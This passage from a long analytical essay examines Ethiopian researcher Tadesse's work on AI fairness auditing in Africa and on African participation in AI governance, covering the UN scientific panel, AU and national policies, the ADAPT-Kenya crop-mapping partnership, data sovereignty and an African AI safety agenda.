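The skin-tone measure is harder to justify, at least for use in Africa. "Dark" means types V and VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, which an American dermatologist devised to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Sambasivan and colleagues cite this scale as an example of a Western measure that researchers apply elsewhere, and many of their interviewees said it does not suit the range of Indian skin tones. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge that the scale "has its own biases and subjectivity" and say future versions could use another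 one.

They also merged its six types into two classes. Two classes are enough to show that American textbooks neglect dark skin, but many patients in a Nairobi clinic would fall into the same class, and the count would not show which of them the books leave out. *Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks* used the newer Monk scale, which is finer, with ten steps, three of them dark. It also comes from the United States.

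Counting images also isn't enough to determine what share would be fair, because that depends on where the book is used. A book in which a tenth of the images show dark skin serves a Kenyan medical school much worse than a Norwegian one.

### What a scan cannot decide

A scan can only compare groups that are recorded in the data. If the table has no column for livelihood, the 40 errors among herding children are counted only in the figures for their districts. The expected rate matters as much as the columns. If the auditor had set p at 0.4 for herding children, on the grounds that families who move around are hard to assess, 40 errors would be exactly the expected number and the score would be 0. In setting p, the auditor makes a moral decision, before the search starts, about whether to excuse the model for these errors.

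Zhang and Neill's analysis of data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows how much the definition of fairness matters. ProPublica had reported that the tool was more likely to mistakenly label black defendants as high-risk. Zhang and Neill found no significant bias by race. After adjusting for prior offences, they found that the tool overestimated the risk for 202 women whose first recorded crimes were misdemeanours, with a predicted reoffending rate of 38% and an actual rate of 21%.

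The two results are compatible because ProPublica compared mistakes across races among people with similar actual outcomes, while Zhang and Neill compared predicted with actual rates within each subgroup. For this reason, Zhang and Neill distinguish their "predictive bias" from fairness between groups. An African regulator who adopted their scan would also adopt its particular definition of bias.

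The scan also does not show the cause of what it finds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021), which Tadesse co-wrote, used scanning to detect skin images unlike those in a model's training data. Detection worked better on dark skin than on light, and the team could not tell whether this was because the training data lacked dark skin or because the diseases look different on it. The first cause would call for new data, while the second might not be anyone's fault.

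### Who chooses, and at what risk

Even if a fairness definition is chosen in Nairobi or Delhi instead of California, the choice may still belong to a privileged group. Sambasivan's interviewees described India's AI engineers as largely men of privileged caste and class, and one asked, "Then it becomes fairness for who?" Police in eight Indian states used a Western face recognition system that its supplier had retrained on photographs of Indian film stars, who were overwhelmingly fair-skinned. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that localising only a model's fairness can be "window dressing".

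The danger is greater where the law is hostile to a group. Asiedu and colleagues recommend that researchers and policymakers define fairness "in accordance with local laws and beliefs", but they also report that 32 African countries criminalise homosexuality. In their survey, both experts and the public ranked sexual orientation and religion as the least likely sources of bias, so a committee that followed local opinion might well leave out people with a great deal to fear. That risk is a good reason for some protections that a local majority cannot remove, and it counts against the strongest versions of context-specific fairness.

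But protecting a group usually requires knowing who belongs to it, and that knowledge can be dangerous. In 1994, killers in Rwanda used the ethnic labels on identity cards to pick out Tutsi at roadblocks. Asiedu and colleagues mark ethnicity as sensitive and say that health datasets have not historically included it. Without ethnicity data, no one can measure discrimination, which can still happen because a surname or a language can reveal much the same thing.

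Subset scanning worsens this dilemma because it works best with many attributes for each person, and a few of them together may identify a family in a small village. A safer approach would be to collect ethnicity only in a separate test sample, with consent, and keep it out of the records officials use every day. Sambasivan and colleagues suggest data trusts and collective consent, which would give communities some control over such a sample.

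The remaining objection is that local definitions make systems hard to compare. If Kenya audits fairness by livelihood and Ghana by language, neither can tell whether the other has bought a fairer product, and a supplier can advertise whichever test it passed. Some critics of Western frameworks would accept this drawback and go further. *Social justice considerations in developing and deploying AI in Africa* suggests that many principles of AI ethics, including transparency and accountability, may not fit African contexts.

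In the interviews from India, however, people complained that they could not see how public systems worked and had nobody to appeal to. They wanted more transparency and accountability than they were getting. Pasipamire and Muroyiwa (2024), in *Navigating algorithm bias in AI*, argue from their own experience that history and culture shape ideas of fairness in Africa, and they also call for transparency. The real disagreement seems to be about groups, outcomes and thresholds, where global and local approaches can be combined. Sambasivan and colleagues themselves want global approaches that leave room for local needs.

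Every country could report error rates by sex, age and rural or urban residence, and add the groups that matter locally. Countries could also share a scanning procedure, but they should not compare its scores, which grow with the amount of data. If the invented example had 200 herding children and 80 errors, the score would double to about 20.9, although the model would be no less fair to any of them. Because q would still be 2.67, q and the plain error rates are better for comparing countries.

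## African participation in AI governance

To choose fairness rules for the AI systems that affect them, people in Nairobi or Addis Ababa need a place in the bodies that set those rules. Tadesse has contributed to this mainly by helping to run meetings for researchers, and he has also sat on a United Nations panel since February 2026.

### The symposia in Dakar and Kigali

The Dakar symposium took place during the 2024 Deep Learning Indaba. In the programme that IJCAI published, Tadesse and the other organisers wrote that grassroots African research "has the capacity to lead a practical AI for Good movement" by putting less weight on publishing papers and more on involving and benefiting local communities. The day still ended with an hour and a half on how to publish in the IJCAI proceedings.

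A year later, the claim at the Kigali symposium was bolder. According to IJCAI's abstract, Africa's AI researchers are "leading the responsible AI efforts globally". The organisers gave no measure of leadership and assumed it in their questions for the panel. The community is large. Deep Learning Indaba's *Building Africa’s AI Future Together* (2025) puts that week's attendance at 1,000 people from 43 African countries, up from a little over 300 from 23 at the first Indaba in 2017. That growth makes the Dakar claim believable, but the Kigali claim needs further evidence, such as tests or standards that began in Africa and that researchers elsewhere now use. The organisers named no examples of these.

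Their complaint that conferences and journals are not designed for African research has some independent support. In *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa*, Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues (2021) write that computing reviewers insist that authors from the Global South relate their work to the Global North. The symposia offered mentoring, grants and a special volume of the existing proceedings, which help African researchers get into an international venue but don't change how its reviewers judge papers.

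Three of the eight panellists in Kigali worked for Google, Microsoft or IBM. The others came from universities, the journal *Nature*, the UN University and a professional association, and none represented an African government. The programme left 15 minutes at the end for agreeing on an action plan.

In May 2025, between the two symposia, *Nature Africa* published "Africa leading the global effort for AI that works for all". The article has seven authors, with Georgina Curto first and Tadesse third, and five of the seven organised at least one of the symposia. United Nations University's *Africa Leading the Global Effort for AI that Works for All*, an interview with Curto, calls it her article. In the interview, Curto praises grassroots groups such as the Indaba and wants collaboration between Africa and the rest of the world to run in both directions. Tadesse presumably agrees with the article,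 but the interview is evidence only of Curto's views.

The 2025 workshop Centring Data in African AI dealt more directly with power. Its organisers presented African data as a way for communities to gain "agency and ownership" in the AI industry, and wanted to discuss licensing, labelling and stewardship. The listed speakers were Tadesse and the Data Labelers Association, which the workshop describes as a group that Kenyan data workers formed in response to poor working conditions. They were a good pairing because local labelling depends on workers, and the association asks how employers treat them. The workshop's website does not record what Tadesse said.

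### A seat on the UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who will summarise the evidence on AI for governments every year. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that countries approved the panel's members, including Tadesse, by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, recalled the group's demand for "fair inclusion" in global AI governance. The panel has no power to regulate, and Addis Insight's *Ethiopian AI Scientist Appointed to UN’s First Global Scientific Panel* (2026) describes its role as advisory and scientific.

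The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists eight people from African countries among the panel's 40 members, a proportion close to Africa's share of the world's population. Four of the eight are professors at universities in Europe or North America, although one of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. Tadesse, the only Ethiopian on the panel, works for Microsoft. African institutions are less well represented on the panel than African nationals.

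In its first report, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chiefly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) adds that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems. Tadesse is one of 40 people responsible for the report, so it is limited evidence of his own views.

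The same month, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, would co-chair another new international advisory body.

In September 2026, Tadesse told UN News in Nairobi how he thinks African countries should approach AI. In the interview, which allAfrica republished as *Africa Needs Its Own AI Solutions, Not Borrowed Ones, Says Expert* (2026), he says, "It is important to ask ourselves what problems we want to solve first." He says countries should then work out what technology, infrastructure and data they need, and learn from each other's successes "instead of each starting from scratch".

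Tadesse's quoted remarks give advice about priorities and cooperation, and do not mention regulation, enforcement or Africa's influence over international rules. The article opens with the stronger idea that Africa should not copy other regions' systems and priorities, but this is the reporter's paraphrase and goes further than any of the quotations. Capital Ethiopia's *AI is fuelling the ‘Digital Colonisation’ of Africa, warns UN Scientist* (2026) reports the blunter view of Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese member of the same panel, that Africa must develop its own AI or risk depending on others.

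### What African governments have promised

Tadesse's call for cooperation is close to official African policy, though his documented statements do not discuss the African Union's strategy, the Kigali declaration or the Kenyan and Ethiopian policies.

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. This non-binding framework asks member states to build up data, computing and skills, to guard against bias and other harms, and to seek a stronger African voice abroad. In AU-PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*, the deputy head of the AU Commission, Selma Malika Haddadi, describes the strategy's aims as using AI for social and economic development and fostering "homegrown and domestic AI capacity". Those aims would suit Tadesse's emphasis on useful projects. However, according to the University of Sheffield's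 *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*, Bobina Zulfa of the civic technology group Pollicy criticised the strategy's focus on "development and prosperity". She also doubted a forecast that AI will add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030.

In April 2025, almost every AU member state signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* lists the declaration's goals as open datasets, talent, computing, governance and cooperation between institutions. The declaration also includes a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and proposes an African scientific panel, and an African AI Council was to follow. Signatories face no penalty for failing to meet these pledges.

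Kenya's national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, concentrates on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, with skills and ethics in support. It too is a plan, but Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is binding and gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. That right might help someone whose loan application is rejected by a credit model. It does much less for a farming district whose crops are mapped inaccurately, because a crop map describes land and need not identify anyone.

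Ethiopia's government approved a national AI policy in June 2024, and the country has a data protection law. Its results so far are mostly in institutions and training. ENA's *Ethiopia’s AI Moment* (2026), a promotional article from the state news agency, cites the AI institute that Ethiopia opened in 2020 and plans for an AI university. It also celebrates the African Union's choice of Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed as its champion for AI and digital health. Whitehead's *Ethiopia Hosts Pan-African AI Residency for 51 Innovators* (November 2026) reported a new programme in Addis Ababa for people from 12 African countries.

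There is plenty of room for such training. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 156 people, mostly at universities, in five countries. On a scale from 0 to 4, students averaged 1.43 for engagement in AI coursework or research and 0.98 for taking part in AI activities. More than half of the responses came from Ghana. Only about eight came from Kenya, and none of those were from students, so the survey cannot show how well Kenya's strategy is working.

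The best evidence on whether such policies are carried out covers the whole Global South. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using data up to September 2025. Where a country had an active policy in one of the areas reviewed, the policy was binding in 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the North. There was evidence of implementation in 45% of the Southern cases. Only 28 of the 135 countries had set up independent oversight bodies.

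In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation argues that binding rules are rare in the South because poorer countries lack bargaining power, not because they lack capacity. He says they have to regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace. In his own foreword, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes weak implementation to limited bargaining power as well as a lack of money, infrastructure and the capacity to evaluate the technology.

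Residencies and universities should help African countries build capacity, but they will do little to increase bargaining power. For that, the countries would do better to negotiate with suppliers as a bloc. This would be a stronger reason to cooperate than the one Tadesse gave, which was mainly to avoid duplicated work.

### ADAPT-Kenya

Questions of bargaining power arise in ADAPT-Kenya, a partnership to build a national crop data system from satellite images and ground observations. NASA Harvest's *Building Scalable Food Security Solutions with Satellite Data and AI* lists the partners as Kenya's agriculture ministry, the Kenya Space Agency, the East Africa Grain Council, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and NASA Harvest, the American space agency's food security programme. The announcement does not mention Tadesse, but he leads the Microsoft lab's Africa team, and the project resembles his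 land-cover work in Murang'a.

The partners promise open datasets that they will update regularly and publish with their measured accuracy. The models are also meant to be open and to run on any company's platform. Kenyan institutions are supposed to implement and own the system and employ their own technical experts. If carried out, these plans would be a good answer to the worry that Kenya would depend on Microsoft for its agricultural statistics.

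The partners have said less about computing, and their announcement does not specify whose servers will store the data and run the models, or who will pay for them after the first grants end. The Gates Foundation and Microsoft's lab are funding the project, which the lab is coordinating with NASA Harvest. The technical partners include universities in the United States, France and Australia, but none in Africa. Kenya may own the finished system, but foreign organisations have a great deal of influence over how it is built.

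A useful test is whether Kenya could still publish a good crop map each season if both funders left. It would need people to collect fresh labels, staff who could retrain the model, and a computing budget, which may be the easiest to secure. Researchers mapped Morocco in about five hours, and did so cheaply because they used Google's ready-made embeddings. But a Kenyan system that worked that way would depend on Google continuing to publish them. Kenya's drought authority, which now runs its malnutrition forecasts without outside help, is a more encouraging precedent.

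### Can a foreign partner deepen dependence?

The objection to such partnerships is that they may leave African institutions less able to act alone. A ministry might provide data and local knowledge, get a useful tool in return, and find after five years that it cannot replace the supplier. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, describe the expansion of American and Chinese companies in Africa as "something of a digital land grab". Their examples include Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's cloud partnership with G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates.

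Abebe and colleagues had made a related argument about data, comparing the people involved in data sharing to an iceberg. Those above the water have most of the power over policy, while those below it, such as data collectors and the communities the data describes, do much of the work and get fewer of the benefits. They blamed power imbalances, too little investment in trust, and disregard for local knowledge. They also criticised "deficit narratives", which reduce Africa to problems such as hunger and illiteracy. Tadesse's press remarks on malnutrition come fairly close to such narratives, although in the UN interview he also talked about Africa's young innovators and the "existing knowledge and wisdom" of its communities.

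The evidence in that paper is limited but carefully used. Abebe and colleagues interviewed ten African data experts and created fictional characters based only on problems that came up in at least three interviews. This shows that the problems recur, but not how common they are. Co-author Sekou Remy worked at IBM Research Africa, as Tadesse did, so working for a foreign company does not prevent a researcher from making this criticism.

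Company money can still affect what people feel free to discuss. Tadesse's lab supported the Kigali symposium, and Microsoft (2025) sponsored the Indaba that hosted it. A researcher who thought Microsoft had too large a role in Kenyan farming would have had to say so at a meeting Microsoft helped fund. There is no sign that anyone kept quiet for this reason, but a debate about corporate dependence should probably have some sponsors besides Microsoft.

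Many critics want data sovereignty, meaning that a country or community should control who collects, stores and uses data about it, and who gets paid. ADAPT-Kenya's open data, government ownership and local staff each meet part of this demand. With open data, a single company can't easily make Kenya dependent on it, because a rival could build a replacement from the same files. Trained ministry staff can tell when a supplier is overcharging or a map is wrong.

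But open data also makes it harder to get paid. The *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, argues that Africans should get a fair share of the economic value when their data is used. A foreign grain trader who can download Kenya's harvest estimates for free will pay no such share, and may understand them sooner than the farmers whose fields they describe. Kenya could charge large commercial users, but then the data would not be fully open. The country has to choose how much income to give up for wider use, and for basic crop statistics, wider use is probably worth more than the income.

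Government ownership has a different weakness, since a government's interests may differ from its citizens'. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared how the state would use the cameras. A crop map is much less dangerous than a camera, but it could still matter to a family in a land dispute with the state. Data sovereignty for Kenya therefore does not necessarily give Kenyan farmers control over the data. ADAPT-Kenya's named partners do not include farmers, except perhaps through the grain council.

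Refusing foreign partners would also have drawbacks. A ministry without money for its own system would probably fall back on the global maps that did worse in Murang'a, or buy a closed product from another foreign company. The objection seems valid for projects in which the company keeps the model and the skills. ADAPT-Kenya is better designed than that. The terms to look for are a funded Kenyan team, a computing budget that continues after the grants end, and a date on which the foreign coordinators hand over.

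### Useful projects and AI safety

Even well-run local projects would leave out much of what worries Segun and colleagues, who start from harms that AI may do to people who never chose to use it. Tadesse advises starting from a problem and asking what AI could do about it. A health ministry that chooses its AI projects wisely, for example, does little to protect an election from a flood of fake audio.

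They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunction, and wider effects on society. Some of their examples are weaker than others. They cite a BBC article for the claim that AI-altered audio spread during Kenya's 2022 election, but its headline is about misinformation over academic qualifications. Another example, Nigeria's request for the power to delete Twitter posts, did not obviously involve AI. A case from Ghana is better documented. OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments to try to influence the presidential election.

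They also found that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. They propose to:

- put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first in policy
- set up an African AI Safety Institute
- teach the public about AI
- build an early-warning system, with tests of AI models in more than 25 African languages
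- hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

Some of this has begun. The Global Center on AI Governance, where several of the authors work, has since set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. A programme of Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry supports the hub, so this agenda also depends on foreign money, though not on a company that sells AI.

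Tests in 25 languages would require native speakers to write and label thousands of examples, the same kind of local data work that Tadesse's projects depend on. An institute that could test a chatbot in Amharic or Swahili could also check a ministry's malnutrition model. With legal backing, it could stop the ministry from using a bad model, whereas a partner in one of Tadesse's projects can ask for a better one. Segun and colleagues want African institutions that can examine other people's systems, and Tadesse has not gone that far in public. He may get the chance to take a position on the UN panel, where he sits with Bissyandé, one of Segun's co-authors. The panel's next annual report will inform talks between governments in New York in May 2027.
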